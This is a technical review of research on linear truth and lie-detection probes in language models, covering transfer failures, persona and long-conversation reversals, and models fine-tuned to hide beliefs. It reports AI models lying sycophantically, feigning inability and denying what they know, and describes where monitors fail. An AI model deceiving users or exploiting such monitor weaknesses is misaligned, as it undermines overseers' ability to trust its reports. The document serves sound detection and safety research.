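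They added two kinds of lie. For sycophantic lies, they asked the model science and mathematics questions and recorded its answers. They then asked again, adding a biography of an expert user who proposes an answer. They counted the response as a lie if the model gave up its original answer for the user's. In the matching honest example, the same expert proposes the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so agreement alone can't distinguish lies from honest answers.

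In the other kind, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. False statements then count as honest because they follow the instruction, and true statements count as lies. Ying and colleagues call this expectation-inverted lying. They also used earlier tests of insider trading, sandbagging and role-play.

The main probe was a logistic regression on Llama 3.3 70B's layer 33 activations, averaged over the reply. Its AUROC was above 0.95 when it was trained and tested on the same domain. Probes trained on one of the five kinds of truth worked well on the others; for example, a probe trained on definitional truth scored 0.99 on empirical truth. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on the sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies, and a probe trained on the expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. However,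 a probe trained on all domains together did about as well on each domain as the best probe for that domain.

The transfer among the five kinds of truth may be slightly overstated, because Ying and colleagues chose the layer and probe type by performance across these same domains. They also made false statements by altering true ones, and in their examples of direct negation only the false version contains "not", which a probe could use as a shortcut. They varied the alterations to limit such shortcuts, for instance by changing a number or a name.

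The labels partly explain the low score of 0.28. Literally true statements are labeled "lie" in the expectation-inverted data and "honest" in the other data. Reversing the labels turns 0.28 into 0.72, so the probe partly tracks literal truth, but with the wrong sign for its new task. The failure in the other direction, a score of 0.55, is harder to explain this way. A probe that tracked only literal truth would score near 0 on the expectation-inverted lies, and one that tracked only whether a statement suits the prompt would score near 1.

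These labels also limit what joint training can show about truth. A direction that works on both plain facts and expectation-inverted lies must rank true statements above false ones on the facts and below them on the lies, so it cannot be tracking literal truth alone. It might track something closer to honesty, or whether a reply does what the prompt asked for, which would be the same confusion von Klinski and colleagues found in lie detectors.

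### Comparing directions where the data vary

Ordinary cosine similarity between most of the probes was near zero, even for pairs that transferred almost perfectly. Ying and colleagues therefore used a version weighted by Σ, the covariance of the activations in the test domain:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √[(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)].

This measure, called Mahalanobis cosine similarity, gives little weight to the many directions in which the activations hardly vary. Ying and colleagues report that their activations, which have 8,192 coordinates, have an effective dimension below 100 in the main text and below 200 in the appendix.

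The earlier weight vectors (1, 10) and (1, −10) have an ordinary cosine of −0.98. If the first coordinate has variance 1 and the second has variance 0.0001, the weighted cosine is

(1 − 0.01)/(1 + 0.01) = 0.98.

Across pairs of domains, a linear fit of transfer AUROC against the weighted cosine had an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. Near-orthogonal truth directions are therefore weak evidence that two tasks share nothing, but this does not invalidate the transfer failures that Azizian and colleagues measured directly.

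The close fit turns out to follow mostly from the mathematics. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, assume that both classes are equally common and that scores within each class follow a normal distribution. Let s be the gap between a probe's mean scores for the two classes, divided by the standard deviation within a class. The probe's AUROC on the new domain is then Φ(s/√2). Its weighted cosine with the best linear probe for that domain approaches

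s/√(4 + s²)

when the best probe separates the classes very well. The two curves bend in similar ways, so plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line with a slope of 1/√π ≈ 0.56.

| Separation s | Weighted cosine | AUROC | 0.5 + 0.56 × cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.45 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

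The same relation held for gender classification and general language tasks, with an R² of at least 0.93 in every condition, so it isn't specific to truth. It fitted difference-of-means probes less well, with an R² of 0.79. Developers also can't use it to predict failure in an unfamiliar context, because computing the weighted cosine requires a probe trained on labelled examples from that context. With those labels, they could measure the AUROC directly.

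### Removing directions one at a time

Ying and colleagues propose that truth directions lie on a spectrum, from fully domain-general to fully domain-specific. To find the two ends, they used a two-stage procedure called Stratified INLP, after an existing method named iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a probe on all domains together and scale its direction v to length 1.
2. Remove that direction by replacing every activation x with x − (x·v)v.
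3. Train a new joint probe on what remains, and repeat to obtain several mutually perpendicular general directions.
4. With these removed, repeat the same steps on each domain separately to find its specific directions.

Before the last step, they also removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains.

The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading, and the next four also worked across domains. The specific directions remained accurate on their own domains but were mostly near chance elsewhere, which is good evidence that domain-specific directions exist.

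The evidence for general directions is weaker because, as Ying and colleagues suggest, they may be combinations of specific ones. Suppose, as in the earlier model, that each domain had only one coordinate of its own. The sum of these coordinates would work on every domain. After its removal, no second direction could do so, because a direction perpendicular to the sum can't have positive weights on all the coordinates. Five general directions would rule out this simple case. But if each domain had five coordinates of its own, the procedure could build five general directions, each combining one coordinate from every domain. This is plausible, since the last stage found several specific directions per domain.

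Successful transfer from one domain to another can rule out this alternative for that pair. Nothing in definitional training data would lead a probe to include a coordinate that only empirical statements use, so the definitional probe's AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements indicates a shared signal, although that signal might be a confounder present in both domains. There is no comparable evidence for sycophantic lies.

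Ying and colleagues used selective erasure to look for directions between the two ends of the spectrum. They used LEACE, which changes activations as little as possible while removing all the information a linear probe could use to predict a label. They erased the information about one kind of truth, retrained the probes for every domain and tested transfer again.

Suppose true and false definitional statements separate along two directions, u and v, while empirical ones separate only along u and fictional ones only along v. A definitional probe then transfers to both other types. Erasing empirical truth removes u, but the definitional probe can still use v, so it keeps working on definitional and fictional statements and fails on empirical ones. If all three types shared a single direction, the erasure would make all three probes fail.

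In the experiment, probe accuracy fell to chance on the erased domain, while probes for the other domains still worked perfectly on their own data. These probes transferred to some domains but not others, depending on both the erased domain and the training domain. Some directions are evidently shared by several domains but not all.

Ying and colleagues also estimated how much capacity each group of domains shares by fitting a model to the transfer scores before and after erasure. In the fit, directions shared by three to six domains had the most capacity. They assumed that AUROC above chance is roughly the sum of the shared directions' contributions. Since AUROC can't exceed 1, the contributions of strong directions can't simply be summed, so the exact capacities are less reliable than the erasure results.

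### Sycophancy before and after post-training

The distance between sycophantic lies and the other domains depends on post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor, or base model, into a chat assistant. Ying and colleagues' probes for definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. In the chat versions, the probes scored 0.59 and 0.62 respectively, and the weighted cosines were also lower.

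Two Qwen models showed a similar change, but only when the probes used much stronger regularization, so part of the effect may depend on how researchers fit the probe. Ying and colleagues suggest that the shift could explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The two changes occur together, but the comparison does not show that one causes the other. Even in the base models, 0.74 is too low for a useful detector.

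*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) finds more overlap between sycophancy and other falsehoods. Pandey ranked the attention heads in twelve models twice, by how differently they respond to true and false statements and by how differently they respond to users with right and wrong opinions. In the median model, 67% of the top heads appeared in both rankings. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised the rate of sycophantic answers from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on factual statements stayed about the same (69% and 70%). The new post-training in Llama 3.3 70B cut sycophancy to a tenth of its rate in Llama 3.1 70B, but most of the shared heads remained.

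These results are compatible with those of Ying and colleagues because the same heads can write different directions into the residual stream. When the model agreed or disagreed with opinions that have no factual answer, the active heads overlapped with those active for factual errors but wrote a nearly perpendicular direction.

The two studies also derive their directions from different points in the conversation. Pandey uses the last token of the prompt, before the model answers, which tests whether the model has detected that the user is wrong. Ying and colleagues average over the reply to test whether the model is stating something it doesn't believe. A sycophancy monitor might transfer better if it read the end of the user's message, but it would then detect the user's error rather than the model's lie.

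### Steering with general and specific directions

To test whether the directions affect behavior, Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short questions with verified answers. They paired each correct answer a⁺ with an incorrect one of the same type a⁻, such as another person's name, and measured

log P(a⁺) − log P(a⁻)

before and after adding a multiple of the direction at layer 15.

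Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which increased the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5%. The general direction lowered the difference by 0.07, which reduced the ratio by about 7%. The effects were largest on questions where the model already strongly favored the correct answer (+0.10 for domain-specific directions and −0.11 for the general one) and minimal where it favored the wrong one, so steering changed the model's confidence more than its answers.

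The specific directions that helped did so mainly by making the incorrect answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, but increased the incorrect one more. As with concept vectors, stability across contexts didn't make a direction good for steering. But the test contained only factual questions, which favors directions from factual datasets. The sycophancy direction did even more harm than the general one, so the general direction may have failed because it included a sycophancy component irrelevant to factual questions. A test that also measured sycophantic lying would be fairer.

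### Layers, reasoning steps and instructions

Whether a probe works on negated statements can depend on the layer. Poulis and colleagues trained probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was almost perfect on new affirmative statements about cities from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, its AUROC was near 0 in layers 4 to 10, but it worked well by the middle layers.

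The change follows the strengths of Bürger and colleagues' two directions. At layer 7, t_P explains about 0.38 of the truth-related variation and t_G about 0.1. At layer 12, each explains about 0.33, and by layer 16 t_G explains more and t_P less. If these fractions are proportional to squared length, t_P is about twice as long as t_G at layer 7, as in the two-coordinate example above, which also predicts chance performance when the lengths are equal and successful transfer once t_G is longer.

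Bürger and colleagues analyzed layer 12. Poulis and colleagues therefore argue that the two-dimensional picture reflects a transitional stage of the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions. Their measurements support this for Llama 3.1 8B, but the criticism applies more to t_P than to t_G. The general direction, t_G, grows stronger in later layers, which is encouraging for monitoring, at least for simple facts.

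Probes transfer less well to more complex statements. Poulis and colleagues increased the number of steps needed to check a statement. Some statements required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. Others were equations with one, two or three operations. Probes for simple facts transferred to negated and combined facts, and to counting over two cities, which a model can do by checking each city. Performance dropped when the list had three cities.

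At layer 25, a probe trained on two-city lists scored 0.57 on five-city lists, while one trained on five-city lists scored 0.82. The harder task therefore has a usable direction that training on the easier task didn't find. For arithmetic, a probe trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three. With one of the instructions described below, even a probe trained on the three-operation equations reached only 0.59. In that case there may be little for any linear probe to find, perhaps because the model can't check the equation without writing out intermediate steps. The cause is uncertain because Poulis and colleagues didn't measure the models' answers, and the harder statements were also longer.

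Arithmetic truth also became readable at later layers than simple factual truth, so a monitor that reads only one layer may read too early in the network for some tasks. Reading several layers would help only if training included tasks of each kind, since the best layer differs between them.

The type of task matters even when it doesn't involve a long calculation. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, a direction fitted to school science questions raised accuracy on world history questions by 13.5 to 22.4 percentage points. On HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a text, the same direction lowered accuracy by 11.0 to 26.7 points. A direction fitted to HellaSwag itself helped one model by 6.3 points and hurt another by 4.7, so part of the failure comes from using this type of direction for the task at all.

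Instructions also changed the directions. Poulis and colleagues compared plain statements with the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple facts, the two directions were almost orthogonal, and probes trained on plain statements did much worse at some layers when the instruction was present. Different wordings of the instruction gave similar directions. The question had little effect without the word "Answer", which suggests that the direction changes when the model is about to give a verdict.

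The instruction could also improve transfer. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-operation equations scored an average of 0.96 on simple factual tasks without an instruction and 1.0 with one. A probe trained on two-operation equations transferred weakly to the same tasks without an instruction but reached 0.96 with one. Meaningless text of the same length shifted the directions somewhat but didn't produce this improvement. In the Gemma models, by contrast, the instruction mainly helped transfer from the harder factual tasks to the simpler ones. A developer could add such an instruction to a copy of the conversation before reading the activations, if the probe was trained on data in the same format.

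### Invariance or only coverage

Ying and colleagues tested their joint probe only on new examples from its training domains, a test that a sum of unrelated domain-specific directions could also pass. They recommend diverse training data but warn that "coverage is never guaranteed".

Testing a lie detector for invariance means holding out whole kinds of lie from training. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, using about 200,000 labelled examples from 12 settings in which models produced their own lies. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether a transcript contained a lie, training on half the kinds of lie and holding out the rest. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds used in training, but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on the others, barely better than just asking the model.

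Combining more datasets didn't improve transfer. Training on one form of pretended inability, denying an ability to draw with text characters, transferred to another, playing chess badly on purpose. Training on factual lies didn't transfer to role-play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their categories of lies did.

These detectors were fine-tuned models rather than linear probes, so they could overfit to the training settings in many more ways. The labels were also uncertain, and a check by GPT-5 changed about a quarter of them. Liu and colleagues found that adding datasets did help linear probes on unfamiliar tasks. However, their data concerned correct and incorrect answers, which may have more in common across tasks than different kinds of lies do.

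Even the direction that solves the negation problem might only cover the cases in its training data. In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, Bürger accepts that t_G could be a combination of other features, because nobody can test every shift. He points to its success on new topics, statement types and realistic lies as evidence of robustness, but agrees that more tests are needed. One concern in that discussion is that a feature which changes sign in French text will look invariant if all the training statements are in English.

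Adding French to the training data isn't enough to isolate t_G if all the French is negated. Suppose the training data is half affirmative English and half negated French. Features that flip only with negation or only with French cancel out. But a feature that flips when exactly one of the two is present has the same sign in both environments. The difference of means becomes t_G plus this feature's direction, and if the feature is stronger than t_G, the probe will invert on negated English. IRM can't detect the problem either, because the feature is equally predictive in both environments.

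Training on all four combinations of language and polarity would remove all three kinds of feature. Ten two-valued attributes have 1,024 combinations. A developer may not need them all, because most of the corresponding features may be weak or absent, but varying one attribute at a time doesn't test for features that depend on two.

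## Do directions survive personas and long conversations?

A persona can change which answer a language model is instructed to give, which answer it is most likely to give, and which answer its character believes. When the model plays a flat-earther, all three become false. A truth probe that relied on any of them would work on ordinary assistant replies but fail on the flat-earther's. A long conversation can have the same effect without anyone assigning a role.

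### Comparing answers under the same persona prompt

Von Klinski and colleagues wrote system prompts for 15 characters who deny established facts. Five are contemporary, such as an astrologer, five are fictional, such as a Party member from Orwell's *1984*, and five are historical, such as a Ptolemaic astronomer. The prompts name the character but don't list beliefs or tell the model how to answer. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 questions twice, once in character and once as a helpful assistant, for a total of 8,916 responses. A human reviewer confirmed that every in-character answer was false and every assistant answer was true.

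In these data, every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt, so a probe could separate them perfectly by detecting role-play. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore inserted both the true and false answers after the same persona prompt and, as a control, after the assistant prompt. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, averaged over the 15 personas.

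| Training data of the probe | Each answer under its own prompt | Both under the persona prompt | Both under the assistant prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.976 |
| Honest-or-deceptive prompt pair | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.819 |
| Short role-plays | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.893 |
| Answers to "did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.991 |
| DolusChat, paired true and false replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.986 |
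| Balanced mix | 0.980 | 0.976 | 0.978 |

After the model replies, the user asks whether it lied, and Cooney's did-you-lie probe reads the activation at the model's "Yes" or "No". Under the shared persona prompt, this probe's AUROC falls from 0.901 to 0.328, and the prompt-pair probe's falls from 0.862 to 0.438.

The did-you-lie probe scores 0.991 in the last column, even though those tests also insert text the model didn't write in that context. This suggests that, although inserting text a model wouldn't have written might disturb its activations, this isn't the main cause. The last two columns contain identical answers and differ only in the prompt, so they work as two environments. The model would normally give the true answer under the assistant prompt and the false answer under the persona prompt. A probe that depended only on whether an answer is true would score the same in both,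 and the balanced probe's two scores are nearly the same.

A probe could use tone as a shortcut in both environments. The assistant's answer about the Moon landing cites overwhelming evidence and expert consensus, while the conspiracy theorist calls the hoax obvious. The balanced probe seems unlikely to have learned this shortcut, because it wasn't trained on replies like these and would have had to learn about tone from bare statements of fact.

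The averages also obscure weak results for some personas. For a British wizard from Harry Potter, the balanced probe scores 0.892 on Llama under the shared prompt but only 0.693 on Gemma 3. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models are trained on so much text about such worlds that fictional and real facts are entangled in their internal representations.

### Three confounder tests

Von Klinski and colleagues built three tests to find out what the failing probes respond to. In each test, the false answer has a property that true answers usually have.

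- Likelihood: the model plays a game in which false answers earn points. After many rounds of mostly false answers, the false answer to the next question is the more probable one in every test pair.
- Persona belief: the system prompt describes Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and adds that the reply may agree or disagree with her. The true answer, 42, contradicts her belief without breaking an instruction.
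- Compliance: this is the bracket test from the first section, where only the false answer follows the formatting instruction.

| Training data of the probe (Llama 3.3 70B) | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements in chat format | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest-or-deceptive prompt pair | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Short role-plays | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
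| Answers to "did you lie?" | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Balanced mix | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Von Klinski and colleagues argue that these confounders at least partly explain the failures under personas. Individual probe scores give this only limited support. The DolusChat probe does worst on compliance but still scores 0.901 under the shared persona. Across the nine earlier probes in the full comparison, the rank correlation between compliance and shared-persona scores is −0.18. The model may represent following a formatting rule differently from staying in character, even though both are forms of obedience.

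The mismatch is even larger on Gemma 4. The did-you-lie probe scored 1.000 on likelihood, 1.000 on persona belief and 0.990 on compliance. It also scored 1.000 when each answer had its own prompt, but only 0.171 under the shared persona. Von Klinski and colleagues take this as a sign of further confounders.

Going by the two persona scores together, the probe rated false answers given in character as more like lies than the assistant's true answers. It usually rated true answers that broke character as even more like lies. This order would make sense if the probe responded both to an unusual role and to departures from it.

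### The balanced training mix

The balanced probe is an ordinary logistic regression. Its training data cover cities, Spanish vocabulary and chemical symbols, in three formats with equal weight:

1. The user asks for a fact, and the reply is a true or false statement.
2. The user asks for a fact, and the reply is a true or false statement containing a negation.
3. The system prompt demands the wrong answer. For example, it tells the model always to answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The data include both replies, and "Yes" counts as the true one.

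In the third format, obeying means answering falsely, and the model assigns the false answer more than 99% of the probability it divides between the two replies. This separates truth from two confounders, obedience and likelihood.

The mix isn't exactly balanced. A true reply obeys the user in the first two formats and disobeys only in the third, so obedience still matches truth two-thirds of the time. In the two-bit model from earlier sections, obedience would contribute ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to the log-odds, so the model's truth signal would decide the prediction as long as it is wrong less than a third of the time.

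The probe differs from the original truth probe in several ways, and von Klinski and colleagues added the changes one at a time on Llama.

| Version | Shared persona | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statements, read at the last token | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Plain statements, read at the end-of-turn marker | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Chat format added | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Demands for the wrong answer added | 0.975 | 1.000 |

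Most of the improvement under personas came from reading a different token, while the improvement on compliance came from balancing. On Gemma 4, balancing seems to have mattered much more for personas too. Under the shared persona, the chat-format probe scored 0.215 and the balanced probe scored 0.988.

The perfect scores on the confounder tests are weaker evidence than the persona results, because the training data already contained similar conflicts. The balanced probe also wasn't the best in every case. On Gemma 3, it scored 0.900 under the shared persona, while the DolusChat probe scored 0.934.

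### Opposite day as a second environment

The personas in these tests come from a short system prompt and last for one question. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) followed a direction through several turns. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions, supplied "Yes" and "No" in turn as the answer to each, and recorded the activation at that word. They then found a factuality direction by fitting a logistic regression on generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum.

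Let φ(q, a) be the score of answer a to question q along this direction, with a⁺ the correct answer and a⁻ the incorrect one. They summarized the separation as

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)], summed over all questions q.

A positive margin means that correct answers score higher overall, and a negative margin means that the direction has reversed. A shift that affects both answers equally doesn't change the margin. For example, scores of 3 and −3 give a margin of 6, and so do scores of −2 and −8, but a monitor with a threshold of 0 would classify both answers as false in the second case. In one of the conversations described below, scores for all answers shifted towards false.

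The first experiment used a prompt that said it was "opposite day" and gave two examples of reversed answers. The model's accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, and the margin on new questions became negative. A direction for ethics also reversed. Without this prompt, the true answer was always the expected one, so the training data had the perfect aliasing that Jayabahu describes.

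Lampinen and colleagues then refitted the factuality direction on questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt. This amounts to testing invariance across two environments. The link between truth and the expected answer reverses from one to the other, so even an ordinary logistic regression can't rely on the expected answer.

Lampinen and colleagues tested the refitted direction on two conversations that Gemma had not written, replaying them as if it had. In one, which came from earlier research, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for generic questions but became negative for questions about each conversation's topic. Gemma's accuracy also fell from 86.4% to 36.4% on questions about consciousness and from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras,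 while its accuracy on general facts was still 95.0% after each conversation.

Two environments were not enough here, possibly because opposite day changes the expected answer but not what someone in that role believes.

| Context | Expected answer | Answer the role holds true |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | true | true |
| Opposite day | false | true |
| Chakra conversation, general question | true | true |
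| Chakra conversation, chakra question | false | false |

The first two rows are the training environments, where the role's view agrees with the truth. Suppose that true and false answers differ by 1 along a truth coordinate and by 2 along a coordinate for the role's view. The refitted direction excludes the expected answer but keeps the other two coordinates, so it is (1, 2). The gap between true and false answers is then 1 + 4 = 5 on general questions and 1 − 4 = −3 on chakra questions, which matches the observed pattern.

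IRM would keep the same direction, since the role's view predicts the label equally well in both training environments. To remove it, IRM would need a third environment, such as role-plays in which the character holds false beliefs and the labels follow the facts. The experiment doesn't prove that Gemma has such a coordinate, but any feature with the same pattern would cause the same failure.

The stability of the generic questions is slightly less impressive than it looks, because Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer partly by how well the direction separated generic questions in these same conversations. However, the order of the results was the same at every layer they checked. The consciousness labels are also debatable because they assume the model has no subjective experience. The chakra conversation mostly avoids this problem.

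The balanced probe of von Klinski and colleagues also learned from demands for wrong answers, and it mostly kept working under personas on the same model, Gemma 3 27B. The results may differ because the studies probe different tokens and use different questions. A model that has apparently defended a claim for several turns may also be more committed to it than one given only a short system prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues leave long conversations to future work, so it isn't known whether their probe would reverse there too.

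### Arguments, stories and steering

Replaying someone else's conversation is artificial, so Lampinen and colleagues also repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies. The margins changed similarly. In another test, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the direction flipped depending on which side Gemma was playing. These quick reversals suggest role-play rather than a lasting change in the model's knowledge.

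A correction undid only part of the effect. After a final exchange in which the model criticized its own claims about chakras, the margin for chakra questions moved back towards the correct answers but did not become positive. The margin for generic questions shrank, although the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

Stories changed the model's representations much less than conversations did. A story about a civilization inside the sun, apparently written by the model, hardly changed them. A story about a language model that has the same name as the tested model and becomes conscious had a somewhat larger effect. The subject alone therefore doesn't explain the reversals. This is partly good news for monitoring, because openly fictional text seems less likely to mislead a probe than a conversation in which a chatbot gradually adopts a user's delusion.

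Such drift also happens without a script. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked activations along the main axis that separates the roles a model can play. In long conversations, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from the assistant role most often when the subject was philosophy or therapy, and generally remained stable when it was coding. Testing a probe only on coding conversations would therefore leave out the contexts where it is most likely to fail.

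Lampinen and colleagues also steered the model with a separate direction, which they fitted at the token before the answer. Adding it in an empty context made the model more likely to answer "Yes", as intended. After the chakra conversation, it made the model more likely to answer "No" to questions about chakras. The effect didn't reverse in the consciousness conversation, so a steering vector that works in one long conversation can have the opposite effect in another. These experiments don't test whether the factuality direction itself affects behavior, because that direction comes from a different token.

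### Whose beliefs should a probe report?

Calling these reversals failures assumes that the probe's output should match what the assistant would say outside the role. Von Klinski and colleagues make this assumption explicit. They define a model's default belief as the answer it gives consistently as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They check consistency with five sampled replies per question and keep only questions where the default answer is correct. Any reply that contradicts that answer then counts as a lie, even if it suits the character, because the user receives the same false content whatever the model's internal reason for producing it.

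Cooney defines a lie more narrowly, as a false statement that the model believes to be false in the context where it makes the statement. By this definition, a model that sincerely adopted a character's beliefs would not be lying, so a low score under the shared persona would not necessarily be an error.

Another option is to label statements by whether they contradict the current character's beliefs, much as Ying and colleagues do for expectation-inverted lying. The labels under the shared persona then swap, and the did-you-lie probe's score on Gemma 4 rises from 0.171 to 0.829. But when each answer follows its own prompt, both answers are sincere by this standard, so a good probe should not separate them. The did-you-lie probe separated them perfectly, so it is an unreliable detector under either definition.

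Another option is to measure what the model still treats as true while it plays a role. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin. They then scored claims that the figure would have believed but are now known to be false, such as the existence of a luminiferous aether. The scores below are for Llama 3.3 70B, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one.

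| Change to the model | Rise in truth score | False claims defended when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% |

In the last row, training on a narrow set of harmful data, such as bad medical advice, made the model harmful more generally. The false claims in that row differ from those in the other rows, and its truth score covers the ones that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible. Sturgeon and colleagues also found that prompting alone changed the model's outputs but had little effect on its representation of truth.

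This supports the default-belief standard for personas that come only from a prompt, because the model seems to keep its ordinary view of the facts. The standard is less useful after deeper training, since the default assistant may then hold the false belief itself. The evidence on prompts is also limited. Sturgeon and colleagues placed the claims in the user's message, and von Klinski and colleagues point out that this doesn't show whether the model would have made them itself.

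The default-belief standard is hardest to defend for contested claims. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) trained truth and morality probes on uncontroversial examples without a persona. They then told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. The probes mostly remained accurate on ordinary facts and moral questions. For controversial claims that liberals tend to endorse, the linear truth probe's median probability of "true" was 86% without a persona, 98% with the liberal persona and well below 50% with the conservative one. Lampinen and colleagues found the same division between general facts and role-relevant claims in the conversations they studied.

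Morality probes diverged even more. Depending on the type of probe, the median probability of "acceptable" for conservative moral positions was 3% to 21% under the liberal persona and 67% to 97% under the conservative one. Without a persona, the model tended to endorse liberal positions. A detector that treated the default assistant's views as the standard would therefore flag many conservative opinions as dishonest merely because they differed from the assistant's. Von Klinski and colleagues avoid this problem by using only questions with an established answer.

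A monitor could instead measure separately whether a statement conflicts with established facts and whether it conflicts with the role. A chatbot voicing a novelist's villain and one encouraging a delusion might get the same two readings, so someone would still have to judge whether the user understands that the statements are fiction.

### Larger models and trained liars

Cooney examined whether lies become easier to detect as models grow more capable, using 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. System prompts made the models either honest or dishonest about trivia they could answer correctly. Cooney compared four detectors: the did-you-lie probe, the prompt-pair probe, a classifier based on the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes/no questions, and a language model that judged the written reasoning and reply.

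All four tended to do better on more capable models, but the trend is loose, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. For example, the did-you-lie probe had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest replies) of 0.73 on Kimi K2.6, the most capable model in the set, but 0.93 on the much smaller Qwen 3.5 27B.

The honest and dishonest replies followed different system prompts, as in the original persona data, so more capable models may just have a clearer representation of the instruction to lie. Cooney also did not study the effect of an active persona, which might be worse in larger models. Lampinen and colleagues found little change over a conversation in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, clear reversals at 12 billion and the strongest reversals at 27 billion.

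The 13 models that Cooney trained to hold hidden beliefs lie without being prompted to. One assumes that the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Cooney fitted new detectors for each trained model, so an outdated direction can't explain the drop in performance. The table gives medians, and the prompted results come from the models before this training.

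| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Prompt-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The prompt-pair probe still ranks lies above honest replies 75% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is close to chance, so its threshold transferred even worse than its direction. Cooney had set every threshold to flag 1% of ordinary replies. Threshold errors can also distort published results. The code that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues released set the threshold using individual tokens instead of whole replies. Correcting this lowered the probe's detection rate on deceptive role-play replies from 96% to 73.2%.

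The two probes seem to fail for different reasons. When Cooney gave a model that had not been fine-tuned the secret about the user's gender in a system prompt, the did-you-lie probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so fine-tuning probably caused that probe's decline. The prompt-pair probe stayed at 0.50, which suggests it can't detect this kind of lie even when the instruction is in the prompt.

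The judge that read the written reasoning did best on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But Cooney had used the same reasoning to verify what the models believed, which gave this judge an advantage. Any test of hidden beliefs has a version of this problem, because researchers can only include beliefs that some existing method can reveal. Such tests are therefore most likely to leave out the lies that are hardest to detect.

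## Do harmfulness detectors hold up in deployment and after further training?

Simple probes for harmful requests often fail on new datasets, but better designs have worked well enough for Google to deploy them. Harmfulness should be an easier test case than lying for whether a direction found on one dataset works on another, because people can usually label a harmful request directly from what the user asked for, whereas identifying a lie requires working out what the model believes.

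### Probes that learn the form of a request

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained classifiers on the final-layer activation at the last token of a prompt. They used seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The classifiers were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. The table shows the share of prompts from three other datasets that the classifiers flagged as harmful, as a range over the seven models.

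| Harmful training data | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 12.4–20.8% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 4.8–11.0% | 0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

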